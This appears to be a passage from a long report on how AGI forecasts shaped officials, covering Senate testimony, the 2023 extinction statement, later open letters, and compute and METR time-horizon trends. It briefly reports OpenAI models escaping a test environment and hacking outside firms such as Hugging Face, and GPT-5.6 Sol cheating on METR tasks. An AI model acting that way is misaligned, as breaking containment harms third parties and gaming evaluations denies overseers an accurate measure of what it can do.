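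Russell said that language models were a piece of the AGI puzzle, though nobody yet knew how the piece fitted. In his written testimony, he recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933. Blumenthal retold the story and concluded that people repeatedly underestimate human ingenuity. Herbert Simon's chess prediction erred in the other direction, since it came true three decades late. Such anecdotes show that experts can be too pessimistic or too optimistic, but they don't help much in deciding which way the experts are wrong this time.

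The other senators seemed less interested in dates. Amy Klobuchar asked about fake election advertisements, and Marsha Blackburn about musicians in Nashville. Hawley asked about Google's stake in Anthropic, low-paid workers in Kenya and what would happen to the supply of AI chips if China invaded Taiwan. Amodei answered the Taiwan question by saying that moving chip production to the United States might take five to seven years, while the dangerous applications were two to three years away. Forecasts probably influence governments mostly by making existing plans look too slow.

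### How a forecast loses its caveats

Blumenthal summed up the testimony at the July hearing by telling the witnesses, "I think all of you agree we're not decades away" from superhuman AI. "We're perhaps just a couple of years away," he said. None of them had said quite that. Amodei's estimate of two to three years was about biological weapons, Bengio had given a range that extended to decades, and Russell had discussed a time horizon without naming a year. Bengio corrected Blumenthal within minutes, saying that there was a lot of uncertainty, that it could take a couple of decades, and that research was impossible to predict.

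Still, Blumenthal's views had changed a lot in ten weeks. In May he had understood a warning about superhuman AI as a warning about jobs. In July he described an AI that could design a pandemic virus by itself, and said the witnesses' written testimony had reinforced such fears. Of all the officials in these transcripts, he comes closest to saying that testimony affected what he believed. The testimony can't have been the only influence, since the statement on extinction risk had come out in between, and people at home in Connecticut kept telling him that AI was scary.

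Just before the Bletchley summit, Clifford repeated Amodei's warning in an article for British politicians, PoliticsHome's *Britain can become a leader in AI safety*. He wrote that Amodei had warned senators that people could misuse models as powerful as the ones due in 2024 "on a grand scale". In his spoken testimony, Amodei had put the serious biological danger two to three years away, between the middle of 2025 and the middle of 2026. Clifford's version put it at least several months earlier and left out the words "incompletely and unreliably". The article also said that the next models would reportedly involve 100 times more investment. When Clifford spoke to MPs in November, he gave a more careful figure of 10 to 100 times.

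I doubt that anyone intended to mislead, and a short article has no room for caveats.

The bigger problem is that officials can count the same evidence more than once. Suppose an official hears the warning from Amodei, a senator and the prime minister's representative, and each time doubles the odds of serious danger within a few years. The odds rise eightfold, but if all three warnings are based on one company's study, the odds should only have doubled.

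### Former insiders, September 2024

On 17 September 2024 the same subcommittee heard from people who had left the big AI companies. William Saunders, who had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, was the most specific about AGI. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) used OpenAI's own definition of AGI. According to The Decoder's *AGI system could be built in as little as three years*, he warned that someone could build it in as little as three years, or by September 2027. That is the early end of a range, much like Bengio's "few years".

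The other witnesses were Helen Toner; Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher; and David Evan Harris, a policy adviser in California (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*). The Decoder reports that Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the senators about cases where companies ignored safety concerns to release products.

Former employees are better witnesses than chief executives in one respect, because they no longer have a product to promote. Saunders told the hearing that he had resigned because he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI by itself, according to TechTarget. But most people who resign over AGI think it is coming soon. A colleague who expected it in 2060 would have had less reason to leave and much less reason to testify. The senators could learn from Saunders that at least one well-placed person took a three-year timeline seriously, but not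 how common his view was inside the company.

### Private briefings since 2024

The companies' private message also changed with the audience. In November 2024 Hassabis, who had briefed Sunak the year before on whether AI was an existential threat, spoke to the cabinet of the new prime minister, Keir Starmer. This time he presented AI as a way to get economic growth and a more productive state. Simon Case, then the head of the civil service, told Dunn that ministers had just discovered how hard their jobs were and that the presentations made them think, "This is the way out of this problem." Case was in the room and spoke on the record, so his account is good evidence that the briefing changed ministers' view of what AI could do for them. However, they could have become just as enthusiastic without expecting AGI.

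In January 2025, news reports said that Altman would brief US officials behind closed doors on 30 January. Speculation spread online that OpenAI had built AGI or was about to, and some people changed their AGI timelines just because they knew a secret briefing was coming. Altman publicly denied the speculation and told people to lower their expectations.

Altman returned to Washington at the end of July 2026. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, his meetings with the White House and other administration officials were mainly about the abilities of Astra, a family of models that OpenAI had not yet released. He also discussed building tools that would let the government slow AI development if it ever needed to.

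Outsiders can usually find out who attended such a meeting and roughly what it was about, but they rarely learn which tasks the company chose to show, how often the model failed at them, or whether anyone asked about either. When Biden tried ChatGPT in 2023, his own staff picked the questions, and the product was already public. A company previewing an unreleased model can choose both the questions and when to show it. Some officials probably insist on their own tests, but a readout wouldn't normally include them.

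Some of Astra's abilities were easier to check than most of what officials had heard in private. That same week OpenAI announced that an internal version of the model was behind advances on ten major open problems in mathematics and related fields. Mathematicians can check a published proof without trusting OpenAI, which nobody could do with any date for AGI that Altman might have mentioned in the same meeting.

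## The 2023 statement on extinction risk and later open letters

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included three company heads, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such worries only in private.

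More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the 2023 statement, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Ian Goodfellow, who wrote OpenAI's 2016 comment to the White House. That comment had not argued for a short timeline. No leader from Meta signed, including Yann LeCun, who led the company's AI research and had shared a Turing Award (computing's highest prize) with Hinton and Bengio.

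The statement is 22 words long and contains no date, probability or proposal. Hendrycks told Roose that he wanted people who disagreed about particular risks and remedies to be able to sign it. Someone who expected AGI in 2027 and someone who expected it in 2090 could both have signed. Goodfellow's signature therefore doesn't show whether his timeline had shortened since 2016, and he may just have become more worried.

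### The pause letter of March 2023

Two months earlier, another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, had published a longer letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. It also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm caused by AI. It gave no date for AGI either, but described existing systems as "becoming human-competitive at general tasks".

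Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Bengio signed the pause letter, but few people at the leading labs did. Altman complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". In *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, Meyer (2023) pointed out that the 22-word statement was hardly more nuanced, but it dropped the call for a pause, so Altman could sign it without promising to do anything.

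When asked about the pause letter in late March, the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, did not say whether the administration would urge Congress to regulate AI, according to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*. The next day a reporter quoted a MIRI researcher's warning that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die". Jean-Pierre and several others in the room chuckled, Asher (2023) wrote in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*.

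On 30 May, a reporter asked whether Biden agreed that AI posed an extinction risk, and nobody seems to have laughed. In the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), Jean-Pierre replied that AI was among the most powerful technologies of the time and that its risks had to come first, but she didn't say whether Biden agreed. She also called the statement a letter from "Elon Musk and CEOs". Musk had not signed it, so she had probably confused it with the pause letter. The change in tone may be partly due to the new signers, but the March question was also much easier to laugh at.

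### Sunak and von der Leyen quote the statement

Rishi Sunak shared the statement on Twitter within hours, writing that the government was "looking very carefully at this", and told broadcasters he wanted to reassure people, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. In Washington a week later, he said he wanted to avoid "scaremongering", LBC reported in *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics* (2023). On 12 June, with Hassabis beside him, he was asked whether he himself believed there was an existential risk. He talked first about jobs and misuse, then about risks that "some would call existential", according to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*.

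Sunak was more direct on 26 October, when he read out the whole statement at the Royal Society and attributed it to "hundreds of the world's leading AI experts". He said that when so many of the technology's biggest developers were themselves warning of these risks, leaders had a responsibility to take them seriously. He also announced that Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*).

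Sunak's response is unusually good evidence that the statement influenced an official, because he quoted it, said why it mattered to him and announced an institution to deal with the problem. The statement can't explain everything he did, since his £100 million task force predated it. He became more concerned about AI's dangers without adopting a short timeline for AGI. He called loss of control an unlikely and extreme case, said some experts thought it would never happen, and told the public not to lose sleep over it "right now".

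Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her State of the Union address to the European Parliament in September 2023. She added that AI was moving "faster than even its developers anticipated" and that Europe had a "narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it, neither of which is in the statement. She used the quotation to argue for adopting the AI Act quickly and for creating a global panel on AI like the one on climate change. Sunak also proposed such a panel in October.

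### Did Sunak see it early?

According to TIME's two sources, Sunak asked about the statement on 24 May, six days before its publication. He could plausibly have seen an early copy. According to Roose, the Center for AI Safety first showed the statement to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and it then reached several of the major labs, where some employees signed it. The company heads could easily have signed by 24 May, and someone could have told Downing Street.

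The sources may also have confused it with something else, possibly a blog post that OpenAI's leaders published that same week. The post called for an international AI agency modelled on the one for nuclear power, so the nuclear comparison was already public. The sources are less likely to have confused it with the pause letter, which Altman and Hassabis hadn't signed and which doesn't compare AI with nuclear war. The official record of the meeting mentions "existential threats" but not any declaration. When Sunak mentioned the meeting to broadcasters on 30 May, he said it had been about guardrails and regulation.

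The conflict remains unresolved. The company heads clearly discussed extreme risks with Sunak before the statement came out, so its publication cannot have first interested him in those risks.

### Why a sentence without a date seemed urgent

Governments prepare for pandemics and nuclear war without knowing when either will happen. In 2023, ministers had just been through a pandemic that few had planned for properly. Hendrycks referred to that experience in the Center for AI Safety's press release, saying that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19" and that it was not too early to set up institutions for AI.

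His argument works even for someone who expects AGI to take decades. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI will arrive within ten years, and that building competent regulators and testing teams would also take ten years. The minister's best guess may still be 2060, but waiting until AGI looks close would mean a 10% chance of being unprepared. The White House concluded in 2016 that long-term worries should have little influence on current policy. Listing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics was a way to reject that conclusion without disputing how far away AGI was.

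Officials may also have used the signatures to guess when the signatories expected trouble. Executives seldom issue joint warnings about dangers many decades away, so a minister could reasonably have concluded that these executives expected it sooner. But the signatures were weak evidence of this, because signing took a few minutes and committed nobody to anything.

### What the signatures were worth

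The company heads' signatures are hard to interpret. Meyer argued that the statement's lack of detail appealed to them strongly, because it let them make their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do. Sunak treated the same signatures as an admission against interest, since companies don't usually warn that their products could kill everyone. Both readings are reasonable, because sincere fear and a desire for publicity would each have been a reason to sign.

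The academics' signatures are more credible. Bengio and Russell worked at universities and had no frontier model to sell. Hinton had left Google that month and said he did so to speak more freely about AI's dangers. All three had spent decades in the field and stood to gain much less than Altman if governments came to see AI as extremely powerful.

Even so, the 350 signers did not all judge the risk independently. Hinton was among the first to see the statement, and his name probably encouraged others to add theirs. Some signers were not AI specialists, such as the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. McKibben told Meyer that he had seen the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might address one of these problems in time. That hope was a decent reason to sign, but it did not add new evidence about AI.

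A list of signatures also leaves out the people who refused to sign. A survey such as the one by Grace and colleagues includes doubters, so it is a better guide to what researchers in the field think.

Officials could learn from the independent signers that several of the most respected AI researchers, who had little to gain, thought the risk of extinction deserved government attention. The statement was expert opinion rather than independent analysis, and its single sentence included no evidence or reasoning that officials could check.

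### The objection about present harms

Critics said the statement diverted attention from the damage AI was already doing. Emily Bender, a computational linguist, wrote that people should worry about the real harms companies were causing "in the name of 'A.I.'", not about Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Meyer made a similar complaint, adding that AI might gradually damage society as social media had, and that a moral panic about extinction would probably lead to bad policy.

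Hendrycks replied that regulators could deal with "urgent, ongoing harms" such as disinformation at the same time. Most of the officials who quoted the statement tried to do both. Von der Leyen used the statement to promote a law whose high-risk rules cover uses such as screening job applicants. Sunak gave his new institute a remit that ranged from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks.

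But an institute's remit doesn't show how it will divide its staff, and a minister has limited time for AI. Bender's objection is strongest where officials lack the time or money to do both, and Hendrycks's reply doesn't really address that case.

### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which made a much stronger demand than its earlier one. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The preamble's only reference to timing is that many leading companies aim to build superintelligence "in the coming decade", which is a goal rather than a forecast.

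Hinton and Bengio signed again. The other early signers were politically mixed and included Steve Bannon, a former Trump aide, and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser, according to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). Prince Harry and the rapper will.i.am also signed, Semafor reported in *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). The organisers' list of prominent names includes no head of a frontier developer, which is unsurprising because several of them were trying to build the technology the signers wanted banned.

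The 2025 statement later passed 70,000 signatures. The count is better evidence of public feeling than of expert opinion, because anyone could sign. No government seems to have replied publicly. Sunak had cited the developers' own warning as his reason to act in 2023, but officials did not have that reason to act on the 2025 statement.

### "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026

Many insiders signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of 28 July 2026. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but it does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signers argue that each company and country faces too much competitive pressure to slow down alone.

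More than 1,100 employees of frontier companies signed on the first day, and the total had reached 1,324 by early August, according to Willison (2026). The signers included Amodei, who had called for mandatory safety testing a day earlier, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier* shows that 267 of the first 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Anonymous signers aren't seeking publicity, but outsiders can't judge their expertise or other motives.

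This letter came closer to giving a timeline than the 2023 statement did. It said that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, added in a comment that the labs were "very close" to AI that could exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Both are developer claims, and although the signers are well placed to know what their employers believe, officials had to take their word for it.

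A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reported that Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion by itself and told law enforcement before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its tests. Officials and other outsiders could therefore check part of OpenAI's account against a victim's. The intrusion was good evidence that models could hack and evade controls, but much weaker evidence that they could soon do AI research unaided.

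Altman said that OpenAI researchers had helped to shape the letter, according to Axios, and OpenAI publicly backed its aim, so the employees who signed it were not exactly defying their bosses. After the break-in he had said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A government scheme that slowed every company equally would hurt OpenAI less than slowing down alone. The letter is therefore weaker evidence of people speaking against their own interests than it first appears, though most of the signers probably meant what they wrote.

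The clearest official response came from state legislators. In a letter of 4 September released by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI wrote that coordinated efforts to "pace the frontier", a phrase evidently taken from the employees' letter, were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. But they also described recent cases of models misbehaving as a "warning shot", so those incidents may have influenced them more than the employees' letter did. Unlike the employees, who had appealed to Washington, the lawmakers appealed to the labs.

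Altman had discussed tools for pacing AI with the White House, but the administration's view of the idea is not public. The administration had been restricting the release of some frontier models for two months before the employees' letter, so it already saw AI as a security problem. But officials who wanted to judge whether AI research was close to automating itself needed measurements of how quickly the models were improving, and none of the four letters provided them.

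## Trend data on computing power and task length

Since the early 2020s, a few small research groups have published charts of AI progress that an official can read in a minute. Of the two most influential kinds, one shows how much computing power is used to train AI models, and the other shows how long a task the models can complete. Both have helped to convince people that AGI is close, although neither marks a date for it.

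### How Epoch AI counts operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The standard source of data on it is Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of notable models. A model can qualify as notable if it is widely cited, sets a record on a recognised test, is historically important or has many users.

Anyone can estimate a model's training compute if the developer publishes enough detail. The usual rule is to multiply the model's number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) by the number of word fragments it trained on, and then by six. GPT-3, OpenAI's main model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion fragments, which gives roughly 3 × 10^23 operations. OpenAI published neither number for GPT-4, so the estimate of 2 × 10^25 in Epoch AI's 2024 analysis rests on indirect evidence.

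That analysis found that the compute used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024. Growth at the frontier slowed to about fourfold a year after 2018, while the compute for the largest language models grew about fivefold a year from mid-2020. The rates depend on some debatable choices. For instance, including two game-playing systems from the AlphaGo family lowers the recent frontier rate from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year.

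The researchers also checked whether the trend would have predicted GPT-4. Growth of four- to fivefold a year from GPT-3 implies that the largest model by March 2023 would have used 1 to 3 × 10^25 operations in training, and their estimate for GPT-4 falls in the middle of that range. The match is encouraging, but both the trend and the GPT-4 estimate are their own.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, the compute used for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months and rising about 10,000-fold in total. In mid-2026, an Epoch AI summary listed the largest known training run as Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released a year earlier, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Either growth in the largest runs had slowed, or companies had stopped publishing enough for outsiders to identify a bigger one. The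 White House's science council had worried about that kind of secrecy in 2016.

### From compute to performance

Computing power matters because using more of it to train models makes them better. In 2020, OpenAI researchers found that a language model's error in predicting the next word falls smoothly as training compute rises. In their data, ten times as much compute cut the error by about 11%. In 2022, a Google DeepMind team revised the recommended balance between model size and training data but confirmed the general pattern. Developers could now partly predict a model's performance before paying to train it.

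Researchers could predict a model's error, but not whether it would be able to write a legal brief or help make a weapon. Matt Clifford made much the same point to MPs in 2023.

Epoch AI attributed about two-thirds of a decade's improvement in language models to scale, and called compute the best available predictor of broad capabilities. There are exceptions, such as Grok 4. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that it was trained on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

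Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, measure abilities more directly, but they quickly become too easy for new models. GPT-3 got 44% on a popular multiple-choice exam in 2020, and GPT-4 got 86% in 2023. Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, consists of questions chosen because the best models of the day got them wrong. The top score was 8% in early 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74% using tools.

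An official who sees several such curves will reasonably conclude that AI is improving fast, but a test that models have nearly maxed out can't show further progress, and one built from their mistakes makes them look worse at the start than they were. Epoch AI therefore combined many benchmarks into one index, though few ministers would know how to interpret its points. On the Epoch AI dashboard, the best score has risen 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that ability.

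### Compute thresholds in American and European law

Biden's executive order of October 2023 made compute a legal threshold. Companies had to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 was trained with a fifth of the higher figure. The order's main reporting rule was therefore aimed at models that nobody had released yet, much like the licensing scheme Altman had proposed to the Senate that May.

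President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. No publicly known model had crossed its main threshold by then, although companies also had to report training that was planned or under way. In Epoch AI's count, the first model to cross the threshold was Grok-3, in February 2025, and the institute expected about 30 to have done so by the start of 2027.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above that threshold poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. A developer can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can change the threshold. GPT-4 probably exceeded the threshold before the Act was finished. At fivefold growth a year, frontier models would take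 about 17 months to go from the European threshold to the American one.

Compute was a practical choice for legislators because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, but learns what the model can do only by testing it afterwards. The two thresholds show that officials accepted compute as a rough warning sign of powerful AI, but not that anyone in Washington or Brussels had an AGI timeline. A law that covers bigger models makes sense whether AGI is five or fifty years away.

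Trend data also reached officials through footnotes. The British government's discussion paper for the 2023 Bletchley summit drew on Epoch AI's research, and later international scientific assessments commissioned by governments also cited METR. These citations show that people drafting official papers consulted Epoch AI's work, and they are better evidence of its reach than the company's marketing claim that "governments worldwide" trust it.

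### METR's time horizons

In March 2025 the testing nonprofit METR published a chart of AI ability in a familiar unit, the time people take to do a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's time horizon as the task length at which the model fails half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may work for much less than two hours, because models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

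The researchers collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files was a particular kind of script, took a person a few seconds. A one-minute task was to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia, and one that took nearly an hour was to study examples of data converted from one format to another and write a program that did the same conversion. An eight-hour task was to make a financial testing tool run 30 times faster. A computer could score every task.

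Skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average then attempted most of the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. For each task, the researchers averaged the times of the people who succeeded. Only about half of the attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and for 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate the times themselves.

Each model attempted each task about eight times. The researchers fitted a curve to the results:

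probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, β controls how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%. The task length at which models succeeded 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than h. A model with a one-hour horizon would therefore complete a 12-minute task about 80% of the time and, because the curve is symmetrical, a five-hour task about 20% of the time.

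GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, reached 110 minutes. Across the whole period the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. From 2024 the horizon seemed to double faster, roughly every four months, but that estimate was based on only a few models.

### From one hour to one working month

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend line to 167 hours, about one month of full-time work. They chose a month partly because new employees start to become useful around then. In early 2025 the best model they had tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of a little under an hour. Going from one hour to 167 takes about 7.4 doublings, which is 52 months at seven months per doubling and 30 months at four.

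| Starting from one hour in February 2025 | Horizon in November 2026 | One-month horizon reached |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 8 hours | June 2029 |
| Doubling every 4 months | 38 hours | August 2027 |
| What METR reported | About a work week (40 hours) | Mid-2027, if the latest pace continues |

The last row comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays METR's findings that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this task length was doubling every 3.6 months. The faster line was almost exactly right, and the slower one was too low by a factor of five. METR had added much longer tasks by then, so the start and end points are not strictly comparable.

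The measurements in between were much messier than the table suggests. In January, the leading model was Claude Opus 4.5, with a task length of about five hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, expected about 24 hours by the end of the year and gave only a one-in-five chance of more than 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein called the reading "extremely noisy" on Twitter, the newsletter Understanding AI reported.

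METR was running out of hard tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, and METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Many of the human times for long tasks were also guesses. In January, METR (2026) had measured times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks.

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some attempts. According to Metavert, the model's time horizon was about 11 hours (a day and a half of work) if those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were excluded, and more than 270 hours (nearly seven weeks of work) if they counted as successes. METR declined to endorse any of the three estimates, which left officials without a single figure to use that summer.

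### How well the curve holds up

Independent statisticians have reanalysed METR's data and found the growth rate more reliable than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by no more than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that doubles every horizon doesn't affect the growth rate, so officials have more reason to trust a doubling time of a few months than a specific horizon such as 40 hours.

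Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI models as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart. This may account for some of the apparent speed of earlier progress, but it can't explain the whole trend, because models have kept up the pace on tasks much longer than 30 minutes.

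Critics also object that nearly all the tasks involve software, which AI might be unusually good at. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) responded by applying the method to other areas, including self-driving and using a computer's ordinary menus and windows. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, though the data were weaker. These results are reasonable evidence that the growth isn't limited to software. They also mean that no single figure describes what AI can do, so a minister told that "AI can now do a week's work" should ask what kind of work was measured.

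The most serious doubts are about real jobs, where the instructions are vague, other people get involved and nobody can score the result automatically. METR's contractors, like new hires, knew nothing about a project when they started. On a small set of METR's own software problems, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times. A model with an eight-hour horizon might therefore handle only the work that an experienced employee does in about an hour.

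Kwa and colleagues had tried to test for this by scoring their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". Models did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones. Even the messier tasks were tidier than typical office work, however, because a computer had to be able to grade them.

By late 2026, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, had given six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own staff, and none met the standard the institute expects of an employee. METR's November update included tasks that need judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff didn't find a single design useful.

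In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their internal use of AI. Naam estimated that the best models of September 2026 would have an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours if METR's chart applied to them. That was 133 times the figure for research work inside OpenAI, which was about 12 minutes.

A gap of 133 times overstates the problem. Naam compared a projected benchmark score for the best model from any company with results inside one company, and the gap fell to 33 times when he compared the same models. An 80% success standard is also harsh if some of the tasks were impossible for anyone. The results look better at a looser standard. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents completed an estimated 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That suggests a 50% time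 horizon of a few hours on real research, compared with a work week on METR's tasks.

The critics are probably right that the benchmark overstates the models' abilities on real work by a factor of ten or more. A constant tenfold gap, though, would delay the forecast date by 3.3 doublings, which is about one year if each doubling takes 3.6 months and about two years if each takes seven. Slower growth in performance on real work would matter far more. Naam argues that growth is slower there, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, but four months of data from one company can't settle the question.

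These trends may also not continue. Epoch AI found that longer training runs had supplied about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, and that this contribution could stop after 2027 because runs can't keep getting longer forever. Companies could compensate by using more chips. Kwa and colleagues thought the trend in task length might speed up if AI did AI research. Most of their uncertainty about when AI would complete month-long tasks came from such future changes and from the messiness of real work, rather than from noise in the data. So far, people who assumed that task length would double every seven months have underestimated progress.

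### Ben Buchanan's trend lines

Ben Buchanan was the Biden White House's special adviser on AI. In March 2025, six weeks after leaving office, he told Ezra Klein of *The New York Times* that he believed AGI was near because of trend lines he had seen in the White House, not because of hype from the companies. He expected extraordinarily capable systems, quite likely during Trump's presidency. He wasn't sure they would be able to do almost any cognitive task within four years, but he expected them to come close.

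Buchanan's statement is much better evidence of a changed timeline than anything Sunak or Blumenthal said in 2023. He gave a period of years, explained what had convinced him and no longer spoke for a president. He did have a record to defend, however, because the administration had restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and those controls look wiser if AGI is coming soon.

METR published its time-horizon study, the source of the most famous trend line, on 19 March 2025, about two weeks after the interview and two months after he had left the White House. Unless he saw an early draft, he must have relied on older trends, most likely in compute, the link between compute and performance, and benchmark scores. He may also have seen classified material.

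Buchanan's trend lines were most likely about computing power. In 2020, as an academic at Georgetown University, he wrote that AI's progress depended on data, algorithms and computing power, and explained what that meant for national security. The chip controls date from October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released. He was probably already inclined to take trends in computing power seriously when he arrived at the White House, so the trend lines may have strengthened his view more than they created it.

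These curves depend heavily on AI companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind discovered and published the link between compute and performance. Epoch AI compiles the compute data independently, but relies on what developers disclose and, increasingly, on what outsiders can infer. OpenAI has also paid Epoch AI to build a set of hard maths problems. Developers often report benchmark scores themselves on the day they release a model.

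Buchanan's distinction between trends and hype still has some merit. Anyone with access to a released model can rerun a public benchmark, so a company that inflated its score would risk getting caught. Nobody can check a chief executive's hunch about 2027 this way. An official who looks at ten years of data from many competing companies is also much harder to fool than one who hears a single briefing.

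But the data alone cannot give a date for AGI. To predict AGI from a compute curve, Buchanan had to assume how much compute it needs, which no chart shows. Kwa and colleagues said that their one-month forecast was about software tasks, not AGI. Buchanan told Klein that someone could, without contradiction, extend the lines on a graph, conclude that AGI was near and still have no detailed plan for 2027. That is fair, but how near depends on where on the graph one places AGI. Buchanan used his judgement to place it, as researchers inside the labs did when they extended the same curves in public essays.

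Officials have since gained some measurements of their own, including from Britain's AI Security Institute, but outside researchers have become more dependent on developers for the most important data. In autumn 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and suggested that progress there might be about twice as fast as it would otherwise be, according to Newsroom America. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Officials therefore can't check the evidence behind METR's conclusion.

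## Insider essays forecasting AGI by 2027

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired two months earlier, published a 165-page series of essays called "Situational Awareness". He extended much the same trends that convinced Ben Buchanan, and concluded that AGI was "strikingly plausible" by 2027. In April 2025 another former OpenAI employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, published "AI 2027" with four co-authors. It is a story in which AI far surpasses the best human experts by the end of 2027.

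### Aschenbrenner's argument

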